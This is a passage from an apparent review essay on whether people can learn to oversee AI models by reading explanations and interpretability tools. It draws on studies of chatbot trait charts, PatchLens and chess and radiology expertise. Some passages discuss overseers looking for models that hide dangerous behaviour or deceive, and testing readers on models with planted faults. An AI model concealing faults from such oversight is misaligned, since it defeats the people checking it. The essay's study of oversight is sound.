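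Every participant wrote a system prompt and then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, where the chatbot would fall between the two ends of each trait. Then 42 people saw the chart, a circle with a wedge for each trait, longer for higher scores. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits, though the software still computed the scores in the background. Both groups had ten minutes to talk to the chatbot and could revise the prompt at any time. Anyone in the chart group who revised it had to generate a new chart.

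#### What people misjudged

The predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. (No participant's prompt produced a positive score for toxicity.) People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest, factual, funny and casual than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious.

Karny and colleagues conclude that people need tools like the chart because they can't reliably anticipate a chatbot's behaviour. The result supports this less strongly than it seems to, because the study compared people's predictions with the chart's scores, not with what the chatbots went on to write. If someone correctly expected a chatbot to be honest but the chart gave it a low honesty score, the chart would be wrong.

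The two scales may also mean different things. A prediction of 8 out of 10 for empathy converts to 0.6, since 5 is the midpoint, but a score of 0.6 means 60% of the highest score produced by deliberately extreme prompts. A participant who answered 8 may only have meant "quite empathetic", and the researchers accept that the conversion could have made the predictions look too extreme. People did fairly well in relative terms. Their predictions were positively correlated with the scores on all 15 traits, and the correlation for empathy was 0.68.

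The count of 11 also includes some errors twice. If someone predicts 0.6 for "honest", but the software scores the chatbot at 0.2 for "sycophantic" and therefore zero for "honest", that one prediction counts as both overestimating honesty and underestimating sycophancy. The total includes both errors for three of the pairs (honest and sycophantic, funny and serious, casual and formal).

#### What the chart changed

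| Measure | Chart | Definitions only |
|---|---|---|
| Different system prompts written | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| Messages sent to the chatbot | 8.19 | 9.13 |
| Satisfaction with the character, out of 7 | 6.21 | 5.97 |
| Trust after the conversation, out of 7 | 5.60 | 5.13 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant. The two groups revised their prompts about equally often, and their final chatbots scored similarly on every trait. The people with the chart nevertheless rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and were keen to use such a chart again.

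The chart had little chance to affect people's revisions because most made so few. Several participants said ten minutes was too short, and some may have thought their first version of an emotional-support chatbot was good enough. One participant did get what looks like a useful warning. They had asked for honesty, and the chart indicated that the chatbot wasn't prioritizing it. "Then the bot presented false information," they wrote. The warning could have been luck, since the scores tracked hallucination poorly.

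Karny and colleagues report that the chart increased trust, but the evidence is thin. The chart group already trusted their chatbots slightly more before they saw the chart, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Of seven questionnaire comparisons made after the conversation, only this one passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the chart had no effect, seven independent comparisons would still produce at least one false positive about 30% of the time.

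If the effect is real, it isn't clearly good. A chart showing that a chatbot is sycophantic should lower a person's trust in the chatbot. The researchers compared average trust but didn't report whether people trusted the more trustworthy chatbots more.

The trial also doesn't show whether the chart helps people predict behaviour. Participants made their predictions before the chart appeared and didn't repeat them afterwards. They only rated how well they thought they could foresee unintended behaviour, and the groups gave similar ratings.

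### Do readers notice when they haven't understood?

People often overestimate how well they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their experiments, people rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, tried to write down how the devices work, and then lowered their ratings. Michael Chromik and colleagues reported a similar drop in 2021. People without technical training who had read explanations of an AI's individual predictions felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested them on it.

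An overseer who reads an explanation and isn't tested may therefore stay overconfident. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports an experiment in which 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanation of its earlier answer and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy on follow-up questions written by language models changed by only −2 to +1 percentage points. The largest gain in accuracy, from 76% to 82%, was on questions that added context. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time. GPT-4's explanations were also ordinary text, with no information about its internals.

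In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap with mechanistic tools. PatchLens lets people without an AI background use two techniques researchers rely on. The logit lens translates the activations at each layer into the words they are closest to, so the user can see how a prediction develops across layers. Activation patching copies activations from one prompt into another, much as Lindsey and colleagues did when they put the California features into the Dallas prompt.

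Thirty-two people used PatchLens, and 29 others used Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of how a small language model is built. Both groups then answered 13 questions about how language models produce text and rated how well they could explain each topic. The PatchLens group answered 57% correctly and the other group 67%, but the PatchLens group rated their understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 against 3.30. Lincroft and colleagues converted the ratings to percentages and found that the ratings exceeded accuracy on six of nine topics for PatchLens and on one for Transformer Explainer.

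The difference in knowledge could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a disadvantage of 2.8 questions to an advantage of 0.3. About a quarter of the difference comes from one question about the model's "weights", a word that the PatchLens tutorial doesn't teach. The conversion of ratings to percentages is also arbitrary. The results do suggest that people can't use their sense of effort to tell how much they have learned. The PatchLens group found their tool less mentally demanding, one of the few clear differences between the groups.

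They also experimented far more. Twenty-one of the 32 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29. Many adapted questions from the tutorial. For example, someone who had seen a question about a favourite colour tried one about a favourite pet. But beginners often can't interpret the results of their experiments. If copying an activation leaves the answer unchanged, a researcher learns that the relevant information is probably somewhere else. A beginner can't tell whether the information is elsewhere, the prompt was bad, or the tool is broken. One participant spent a long time on patching and concluded, "I don't think I got it to work".

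Professionals have this problem too. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists trusted the output of interpretability tools too much and used it to support conclusions that the methods couldn't justify. Those tools estimated how much each input mattered to a prediction, which is much simpler than tracing a mechanism. Users of mechanistic tools may be tempted to draw similarly unsupported conclusions, because a successful patch shows only that one activation mattered for one pair of prompts, and this limit is easy to forget when the answer changes.

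Seeing a model's internals can also make people less confident that they understand it. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to thirteen philosophy graduate students. Afterwards, some students felt better able to explain how language models produce text, and others felt less able. Those who lost confidence had started with the most. One, who had a computer science background, wrote "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". The researchers interpret the drop as a correction to their earlier confidence, because the same students were making competent observations. But people who start with high ratings also have more room to fall, so some of the drop may be a statistical artifact.

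An overseer can look for such a correction by writing down what they expect an intervention to do before they run it. Six of the eight participants in Labarta and colleagues' study stated a hypothesis before they moved the slider. A wrong prediction shows the overseer a gap in their understanding that they might not have noticed, while they can still run another test.

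## Does expertise raise the limit?

Few participants in these studies had much experience with the kind of explanation they were reading. Someone who had worked with attribution graphs for years might handle far more detail, as experts do in other fields. Psychologists have studied this improvement most closely in chess.

### What a chess master remembers

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each saw a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master had no advantage on these random positions, so the master's memory was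 not better in general.

Chase and Simon concluded that the master recognised familiar groups of pieces and stored each group as one chunk. They treated any pause of more than two seconds as a boundary between chunks. In the middle-game positions, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three very common types, such as chains of pawns. On this account, expertise doesn't raise the limit on the number of chunks, but each chunk holds more.

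The master averaged 7.7 chunks per position against the beginner's 5.3, which was surprising because the master should have recalled larger chunks but no more of them. The master may have filled gaps by working out where a piece would normally stand. Chase and Simon cite Adriaan de Groot's earlier finding that people can get over 44% of the pieces right just by setting out a typical position. A specialist in attribution graphs might similarly "remember" an arrow that is missing from a particular graph because such graphs usually have one.

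The experiment had only one player at each level, so it could not have detected a small advantage for experts on random boards. A later meta-analysis, *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (2016), found one, with an average correlation of 0.41 between expertise and recall of random material. Shuffled material still contains a few small familiar groups by chance, which would explain the advantage. But masters still do poorly on random boards, recalling an average of 5.5 pieces out of 25 according to *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory* (Gobet, 2000).

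### Long-term working memory and templates

Chase and Simon's theory could not explain everything experts do. If players kept their chunks in short-term memory, as it held, an interruption should have made them forget the position. Gobet describes a 1976 experiment by Neil Charness in which players did another task between seeing a position and rebuilding it, and forgot very little. In *Templates in chess memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1996), players saw up to five positions for five seconds each and recalled more pieces than the theory predicted. With practice, one master could reproduce up to nine boards with over 70% accuracy, placing as many as 160 pieces correctly.

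In 1995, Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch offered an explanation they called long-term working memory. They proposed that experts learn to store information in long-term memory within seconds and keep in mind only the cues they need to retrieve it. *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory* (Delaney, 2018) traces the idea to people who trained themselves to repeat long lists of digits. For example, someone who knows running times can remember 4, 6, 4 as the start of a 46-minute time for ten miles. An overseer with this skill might work out what happens to "Texas", move on to "say a capital", and recall the earlier result without having written it down.

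Gobet and Simon proposed templates instead. A template begins as a chunk that a player meets very often and grows into a larger pattern of perhaps a dozen pieces, with a fixed core and slots for the parts that vary. Filling a slot takes a fraction of a second, while learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds. A specialist who had read dozens of graphs like the Dallas one might have a template for them, with fixed arrows and slots for the city, the state and the answer. With that template, the specialist would only need to refill the slots if "Oakland" replaced "Dallas".

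The two theories differ most over unfamiliar material. Ericsson and Kintsch suggested that chess experts have a mental framework based on the 64 squares, which they can use for any position. Gobet objects that, if so, masters should remember random positions well when given enough time, but even after a minute they recall no more than 70% of the pieces. He cites an experiment by Pertti Saariluoma in which masters listened to a sequence of moves without seeing a board. Afterwards they could locate over 90% of the pieces if the moves were legal, even when chosen at random, but only about 20% if the moves could break the rules, which was barely more than weak players managed.

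Gobet helped develop template theory, so he was not a neutral judge. Ericsson and Kintsch (2000) criticized his model in their reply, *Shortcomings of generic retrieval structures with slots*. Delaney considers the question open and thinks both mechanisms may be needed. He accepts Gobet's complaint that long-term working memory is a verbal theory whose predictions are sometimes vague.

On either theory, an expert's gains are specific to a field. People can also acquire the memory without the skill. Delaney describes a woman with no experience of chess who learned to memorise positions in 50 hours of training, but this was no use for playing the game. Gobet reports that in several medical studies, doctors at an intermediate stage recalled more about a case than experts did. A memory test would therefore be a poor way to choose an overseer.

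### One display for beginners and specialists

Guidance that helps a beginner can hinder someone who knows more. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues reviewed the evidence for this expertise reversal effect in 2003. A beginner may need a written explanation beside a diagram. An expert who reads the same explanation has to match it to the diagram and to what they already know, which takes up working memory and teaches them nothing. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes a 2010 example in which the effect arose because readers had to refer back and forth between a complex text and its notes.

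Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, which covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 participants. It measured the effect of extra support as

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{more support}} - M_{\text{less support}}}{SD}$$

where $M$ is the average score of each group and $SD$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. For learners with little prior knowledge, $d$ was 0.505. For those with a lot, it was −0.428. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, more support would raise the beginners' average by about five points and lower the others' by about four. In a mixed group with equal numbers of each, the average would rise by less than half a point. A designer who tested a display on such a group might conclude that the extra support made no difference.

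These studies measured how much people learned, not whether they found faults, and many of them found a clear difference only for beginners or only for experts. Still, the result is a reason to give different overseers different attribution graphs. A beginner probably needs the five labelled boxes of the Dallas diagram. A specialist who wants to repair the model needs to see which features inside "Texas" promote "say Austin", and may find the explanatory labels distracting. Software could let readers open a box when they need to see the features inside it.

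A few questions about a changed prompt would be a better guide to which display a reader should get than the reader's job title or stated preference. "Expertise" in this research means knowledge of a narrow task, so a researcher who has spent months on arithmetic circuits may be a beginner with circuits for refusal. Stated preference is unreliable because preference and accuracy often diverged in the experiments on written reasoning.

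### When experience makes people better

Years of experience do not always produce skill. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that some researchers found experts impressive and others found them little better than beginners because the researchers had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had focused on subjects such as physics, where the problems stay the same.

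Shanteau listed the features of tasks at which experts tend to do well. Several of them suit some parts of an overseer's job much better than others:

| Experts tend to do well when | Tracing a route in one graph | Judging whether a model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| They judge things, not behaviour | Mostly | No |
| The problem stays the same | Yes, for one model and prompt | No, users keep sending new prompts |
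| Similar problems recur | Sometimes | Less often, as models change |
| They get feedback | Within minutes, from an experiment | Late or never |
| They can divide the problem into parts | Usually | Only partly |
| Some errors are acceptable | Yes | One error may be very costly |

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reached a similar view from opposite starting points. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment, and Klein for studying how experienced professionals such as firefighters make good decisions quickly. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only if the environment has stable regularities and the person has had a chance to learn them. Learning them takes long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

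They consider medicine and firefighting fairly regular in this sense, but not the future prices of individual shares or long-term political events. An environment can be regular even when outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player often loses a hand, but the best moves improve the odds and players can learn them. Circuits could be learnable in the same way even if suppressing a feature doesn't always have the effect a reader expects.

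Experts may learn rules that don't work if they don't get good feedback. According to a review summarized on the website CogSci Summaries, experts often use rules about interacting factors, such as admitting a student only if both grades and test scores are high, and these rules are a likely reason for poor decisions. Features in a circuit do interact, so a reader can't avoid rules of this kind, but someone who never tests them could come to see interactions that aren't there.

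### How much does practice explain?

Ericsson argued that outstanding performance comes mainly from deliberate practice, meaning exercises designed to improve a particular weakness, with feedback on the results. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara and colleagues challenged this with a meta-analysis of 88 studies. Practice accounted for about a quarter of the differences in people's performance in games and about a fifth in music and sport, but about 1% or less in professions. Practice and performance were more strongly linked in more predictable activities, which fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

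Ericsson replied that many of the studies had counted hours of ordinary experience or group activity that did not meet his definition. He and a colleague later used stricter criteria and calculated that practice explained considerably more. His objection seems strongest for the professions, where few people do this kind of practice at work and performance is hard to measure.

These percentages describe differences between people, not how much practice helps. If ten overseers each practised for 500 hours and all became twice as accurate, practice would explain none of the differences between them, because they had all done the same amount. The meta-analysis therefore gives no reason to expect training overseers to fail, but it does suggest that some would end up much better than others after the same training. Working memory capacity may be one cause, since Delaney cites evidence that people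 with more of it have an advantage in some skilled activities.

Neither side expects years on the job to be enough to make someone an expert circuit reader. An organisation that wanted such experts would have to design exercises with known answers and check who had become good at them.

### Do the same patterns recur?

Chess players can learn chunks because the same groups of pieces recur across games. Hambrick (1998), summarising Ericsson and Kintsch's theory, cites an estimate that masters know as many as 100,000 configurations. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, so a reader who knew 100,000 of them would know one in 300. That could still be very useful if the same small share of features appeared in most graphs.

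The evidence on individual features is discouraging, since Ameisen and colleagues found none that was active on all twelve of their "during" prompts. Larger patterns seem to recur more. On prompts about capitals, the small model Gemma-2-2B had the same intermediate step and the same kind of shortcut as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gao and colleagues found a mistake by reading the bracket circuit of a sparse model, and ordinary models made the same mistake.

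Chess players use such abstract patterns too. Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* reports research by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang, who argue that familiar arrangements of pieces explain only part of the experts' advantage. Experts also recognise strategic ideas such as a "bad bishop", a bishop on the same colour of square as several pawns. Two boards that look quite different can share this weakness. A circuit reader could similarly learn to recognise a direct shortcut that runs beside a two-step route, whatever the features are. The reader would then know what to check first, but would still have to work out what each feature means.

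Saariluoma's experiment with illegal moves suggests that such knowledge would fail on prompts like the scrambled malware request. An expert would find few familiar patterns in their graphs, and might do little better than a beginner on some of the prompts that matter most.

Nobody seems to have given circuit readers a version of the chess test. Researchers could show specialists and beginners real attribution graphs and copies with the arrows rearranged, then ask which box a given arrow leads to. If the specialists had learned genuine patterns, their advantage over the beginners should shrink on the rearranged graphs. The test would also need questions about changed prompts, because memory alone did not help the woman who learned to memorise chess positions.

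### Does the reader find out who was right?

Circuit readers can get some kinds of feedback faster than doctors can. A reader who thinks a feature makes the model more likely to output "Austin" can suppress that feature and see the result almost at once, and can repeat this kind of test hundreds of times.

But a successful intervention doesn't confirm the whole explanation. The reader's description of the feature could still be wrong, as the label for sums ending in 5 was. A reader who forgets this will become more confident without necessarily becoming more accurate.

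Overseers get much worse feedback on their main decision, whether to approve a model. Collins points out in *Expertise*, a set of course notes, that recruiters and admissions officers typically don't see how their choices turn out. Similarly, an overseer may hear about an approved model only if something goes badly wrong, and may never learn whether a rejected model was safe. Being right most of the time also doesn't show skill when faults are rare. If two of 200 models have a serious hidden fault, an overseer who approves all of them without looking is right 99% of the time.

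Planted faults can fill part of this gap. Researchers sometimes train a model to have a specific flaw, as they did with the model that favoured chocolate in recipes. A reader who examines a series of such models, mixed with sound ones, can find out after each verdict whether it was correct. However, planted faults may leave clearer traces than faults that arise by accident, so a good score could overstate the reader's skill.

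### Do models and tools last long enough?

Practice helps only if what people learn stays true for a while. In a laboratory game, players were much less accurate when the meanings of objects changed every few minutes than when they stayed fixed. The rules of chess have hardly changed in centuries, but a reader following interpretability research would have had to learn several different kinds of model component. Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit of attention heads in 2022, Ameisen and colleagues were using the features of a cross-layer transcoder by 2025, and Cammarata proposed going back to neurons in 2026.

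Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can learn very different features, so retraining one could make much of what a reader has memorised obsolete. Neurons avoid this problem because they stay the same for as long as the model does.

Gobet and Jackson (2001), in *In Search of Templates*, give an idea of how quickly people learn. They trained two people who knew virtually nothing about chess to memorise positions over fifteen sessions. Recall and chunk size both grew as power functions, which have the form

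$$R = a\,n^b$$

where $R$ is the amount recalled, $n$ is the number of sessions, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that fit the learner. Each doubling of practice multiplies recall by the same factor, $2^b$. If that factor were 1.2, recall would roughly double between the first session and the sixteenth, but doubling it again would take another 240 sessions. At one session per working day, that is about a year. A reader could therefore become competent with a new tool fairly soon, but might not have time to become an expert before a different one replaced it.

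Some skills carry over to a new tool. Delaney describes a memory expert, Rajan, who could already remember long strings of digits and wanted to do the same with strings of ten arbitrary symbols, such as @ and #. He practised translating the symbols into digits, and after eight sessions he could repeat a string of 26 symbols. Experienced circuit readers may likewise be able to translate the parts of a new diagram into ones they know. They would also keep general habits, such as checking what activates a feature before trusting its label.

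### The comparison with radiology

Radiologists learn to read images that mean little to a beginner. In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second, and the radiologists still judged about 70% of them correctly. Like chess masters, they seemed to recognise much of what mattered at a glance.

Radiology meets most of the conditions for learning this skill. Lungs differ from person to person but have the same basic structure, and new scanners do not change it. Biopsies, operations and later scans often reveal whether a diagnosis was right, and students can practise on large collections of images with known diagnoses. Circuit readers could build a similar collection from mechanisms that researchers have already tested by intervention, and add planted faults. They can also do experiments on a model that no doctor could do on a patient. If the same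 few mechanisms turn up in many models, reading them has a good chance of becoming a real skill.

The less encouraging comparison is with people who select staff or decide on parole. Like overseers, they study complicated cases, form an explanation that makes sense to them, and move on without learning what would have happened otherwise. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence in an intuition is not a reliable sign that it is correct. In a new field, colleagues may also regard someone as an expert for giving persuasive explanations. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler warn against judging expertise by reputation or style of reasoning. They instead require superior performance that the person can reproduce.

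Both comparisons probably apply, to different parts of the work. Kahneman and Klein observe that professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks but not others, without knowing which are which. A circuit reader could become very good at tracing routes and predicting the effect of an intervention, because each mistake is corrected by experiment. But their opinion on whether a model is hiding something dangerous might deserve no more trust than a beginner's, even though it would sound like an expert's.

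Expert readers can also miss what they aren't looking for. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into one set. Twenty of the radiologists didn't notice it. Untrained people missed it too, so expertise didn't cause the problem, but it gave little protection. Delaney cites a related finding that chess masters could get stuck on the first familiar pattern they recognised. An overseer who has learned the usual signs of deception could overlook an unfamiliar fault in the same graph, so it may help to have a second person read it without being told what the first was looking for.

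## What has training people to understand machines achieved?

Researchers who have tried to teach people how a machine behaves have had far less time than the years radiologists spend learning their skill, and their results vary widely. People who checked a robot's rules did poorly even with extra practice. Four chess grandmasters, however, seemed to pick up new ideas from an AI after each studied about a dozen examples.

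### Checking a robot's rules

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time that engineers use to write rules for robots. Researchers often call such rules interpretable because every symbol has an exact meaning. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that made this kind of claim and found that none had tested it on anyone but the paper's own authors, so they ran a test themselves.

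The "STL" in the paper's title stands for signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measurements that change over time, such as a robot's position. Its two main operators are $G$ and $F$. If $\varphi$ is a statement such as "the robot is at the flag", then $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ means $\varphi$ is true at every moment from time $a$ to time $b$, and $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ means it is true at some moment in that period. A specification is a set of rules built from such statements.

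Participants saw the starting map for a simple game of capture the flag, along with a specification for the blue team. They had to decide whether the specification guaranteed a win:

$$\text{for every plan } p: \quad p \text{ satisfies the specification} \;\Rightarrow\; p \text{ wins}$$

Suppose a robot wins by reaching a flag without passing next to an opponent, and its only rule is that it must be at the flag at some moment in the first 30 steps. Many plans that follow this rule win, but a plan that takes the robot right past an opponent also follows it and loses, so the rule is an invalid specification. However many winning plans a person finds, a single losing plan would still prove the specification invalid. An overseer who wants to know whether a circuit could ever produce a dangerous answer has the same kind of problem.

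The 62 participants each judged 30 specifications. They could answer that a specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed blue to lose. On average they were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored 50%.

People tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. In a safety check, wrongly approving a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because it lets a faulty system through.

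Thirteen of the participants knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Accuracy rose with familiarity, but the correlation was only 0.28, and scores varied a good deal among these thirteen. They were very confident in their answers, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

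Unfamiliar symbols don't seem to have been the main difficulty. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Siu and colleagues also cite 1990s experiments in which Rick Vinter tested computer scientists trained in another specification language. Short courses helped them read specifications but not interpret them correctly, and years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

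### Practice with feedback

In a follow-up, also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. This is a form of active learning, in which students do something with the material and think about what they are doing. The study used a similar game with ten specifications and only two answers, valid or invalid, so guessing would be right half the time.

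One group only gave their answers. A second group first had to draw plans on the map that were meant to satisfy the specification, either three winning plans before answering "valid" or one losing plan before answering "invalid". A third group did the same with feedback from software, which rejected any plan that broke the rules. Hurley and colleagues left out eight people who had given up on the task.

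| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew plans | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew plans with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups beat guessing, but the differences between them weren't statistically significant. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the effect of drawing plans with feedback between a loss of 6 percentage points and a gain of 16. That range makes a dramatic improvement unlikely, at least from one session. Participants also spent about twice as long on the task.

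The plans people drew help explain the result. On valid specifications, people who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn plans that followed the rules, but on invalid specifications, rule-following plans were more common with wrong answers. Someone who understood the rules well enough to follow them could draw three legal winning plans, conclude that the specification was valid, and never notice that the rules also allowed a losing plan.

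One participant found a better approach, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. This shifts attention from whether the robot can win to whether it can lose, which is the question that matters. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people who look for loopholes for a living, such as lawyers and forensic accountants, might do better at this than experts in logic. They didn't test the idea, but it would be easy to try with circuits. An overseer could spend the first few minutes looking for a prompt that makes the circuit fail, before looking for reasons to approve it.

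Practice didn't clearly improve calibration either. None of the groups was significantly more confident when right than when wrong. People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, and the correlation was stronger on the questions they got wrong (0.53) than on those they got right (0.32).

### Teaching chess champions

AlphaZero is a chess program from DeepMind that learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search plays out possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the network for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

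They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, the search supplied a best continuation and several worse ones. The researchers recorded the network's activations along these continuations and looked for a list of numbers $v$ that told them apart:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

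$z_t^{+}$ stands for the activations at step $t$ of the best continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ for those at the same step of a worse one. For example, if $z_t^{+} = (3, 1)$ and $z_t^{-} = (1, 2)$, then $v = (1, 0)$ works because 3 is greater than 1. Minimising $\|v\|_1$ keeps most of the numbers in $v$ at zero, as in a sparse autoencoder. An all-zero $v$ would trivially meet the condition, so a working version has to rule that out. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

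Each $v$ was a candidate concept. To find the teachable ones, Schut and colleagues collected positions that fitted each candidate. They trained a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero, to imitate the finished program on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Before training, the student chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

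To test for novelty, the researchers applied a separate filter. They tried to rebuild each remaining $v$ from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and then tried a new set. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. Teaching by example also avoided having to describe ideas that may have no human name.

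| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose a natural square for a bishop. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so the seemingly wasteful detour made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on that concept to solving two of four.

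#### How much four people can show

Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because thirteen whole-number changes with this mix of rises and falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles must have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain may still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin than the published figure implies.

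The larger problem is that the study had no control group. The new puzzles may have been easier by chance, since the researchers divided the puzzles at random and each concept had only a handful. The grandmasters may also have learned a general lesson, that AlphaZero's answer is often the move that looks wrong. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think players at this level are less influenced by such hints because they search for unusual moves anyway.

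The study compared its AI students with a control group that learned from unrelated positions, but it had no such group for the human players. If a second group of strong players had studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and improved just as much on the same final test, the particular concepts would not have mattered. Without that group, the study is good evidence that champions can get better at anticipating AlphaZero after a short lesson, but weaker evidence that they learned the concepts the researchers had found.

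The grandmasters also never saw the network's activations. Researchers used mechanistic work to choose the examples, and the players studied ordinary chess moves. This may be a more practical use of interpretability than teaching people to read circuits. Researchers could pick twenty prompts on which the same unfamiliar feature changes a model's answer, and let an overseer study the prompts and answers without the graph.

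### A basic rule and a correction

Few overseers will be the equivalent of world champions. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, worked with people recruited online and tried to make an explanation easier to learn by splitting it into stages. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) They compare this to physics lessons, where students learn Newton's laws before relativity. Their AI predicted house prices, and the explanation estimated each prediction from four attributes, including living area and the number of bathrooms:

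$$\tilde{y} = \sum_r (w_r + \Delta w_r)\,x_r$$

Here $x_r$ is the value of an attribute and $w_r$ is what each unit of it adds to the price of a typical house. The correction $\Delta w_r$ applies only to houses of 2,500 square feet or more. For example, an extra 1,000 square feet adds \$95,000 to the price of a smaller house and, with a correction of \$120,000, adds \$215,000 to the price of a larger one. The software keeps as many corrections as possible at zero, so that people have less to remember.

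Each of the 160 participants saw one of four kinds of explanation: a single rule for all houses, two separate rules for small and large houses, the basic rule with its correction, or a new rule for every house. They predicted the AI's price for each of 30 houses, first without the explanation and then with it, and saw the AI's actual price after each one.

When they worked without the explanation, people who had learned the single rule were wrong by \$270,100 on average, compared with \$172,600 in the other three groups. More detail therefore helped, but presenting it in stages did not improve accuracy, since people with two separate rules did about as well as people with the correction.

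The staging saved time. People with the single rule or the correction took about 47 seconds per prediction, while the rest took 56. Those with the correction also remembered the explanation's fixed starting amount better than people with the single rule or a new rule for every house, but not significantly better than people with two separate rules. For most of the other numbers, recall didn't differ significantly between the groups. The correction was slightly less faithful to the AI than the two separate rules were, differing from the AI's prices by \$53,800 on average, compared with \$48,500.

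People learned a more detailed explanation and used it as quickly as a crude one, but they still didn't know the AI very well. After an hour and a half with an explanation that had four attributes and one exception, their error was \$172,600, or 29% of the average house price.

An overseer could learn a new attribution graph by studying how it differs from a familiar one, but this would save little work unless the two graphs shared most of their features.

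### Scoring what a reader has to learn

It would help to know in advance which explanations a given person will find hard. Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, propose a score that depends on both the algorithm and the reader. They draw the algorithm as a graph of operations and merge any group of operations that the reader already knows as one. The score is then

$$CC = \sum_n e^{\,C(n) + P(n) + 1}$$

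where $C(n)$ is the number of conditions on operation $n$, $P(n)$ is the number of operations that feed into it, and $e$ is about 2.72. The exponent counts the things a reader must consider together to understand that operation, which makes it a measure of element interactivity.

Their example is calculating a shop's total revenue. Someone who knows only multiplication and addition has to multiply each price by the quantity sold, for a score of $e$, and then add up the results, for another $e^2$. Someone who knows the dot product can treat both steps as a single operation, for a total score of $e$.

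| Revenue from | Reader knows multiplication and addition | Reader knows the dot product |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 10.1 | 2.7 |
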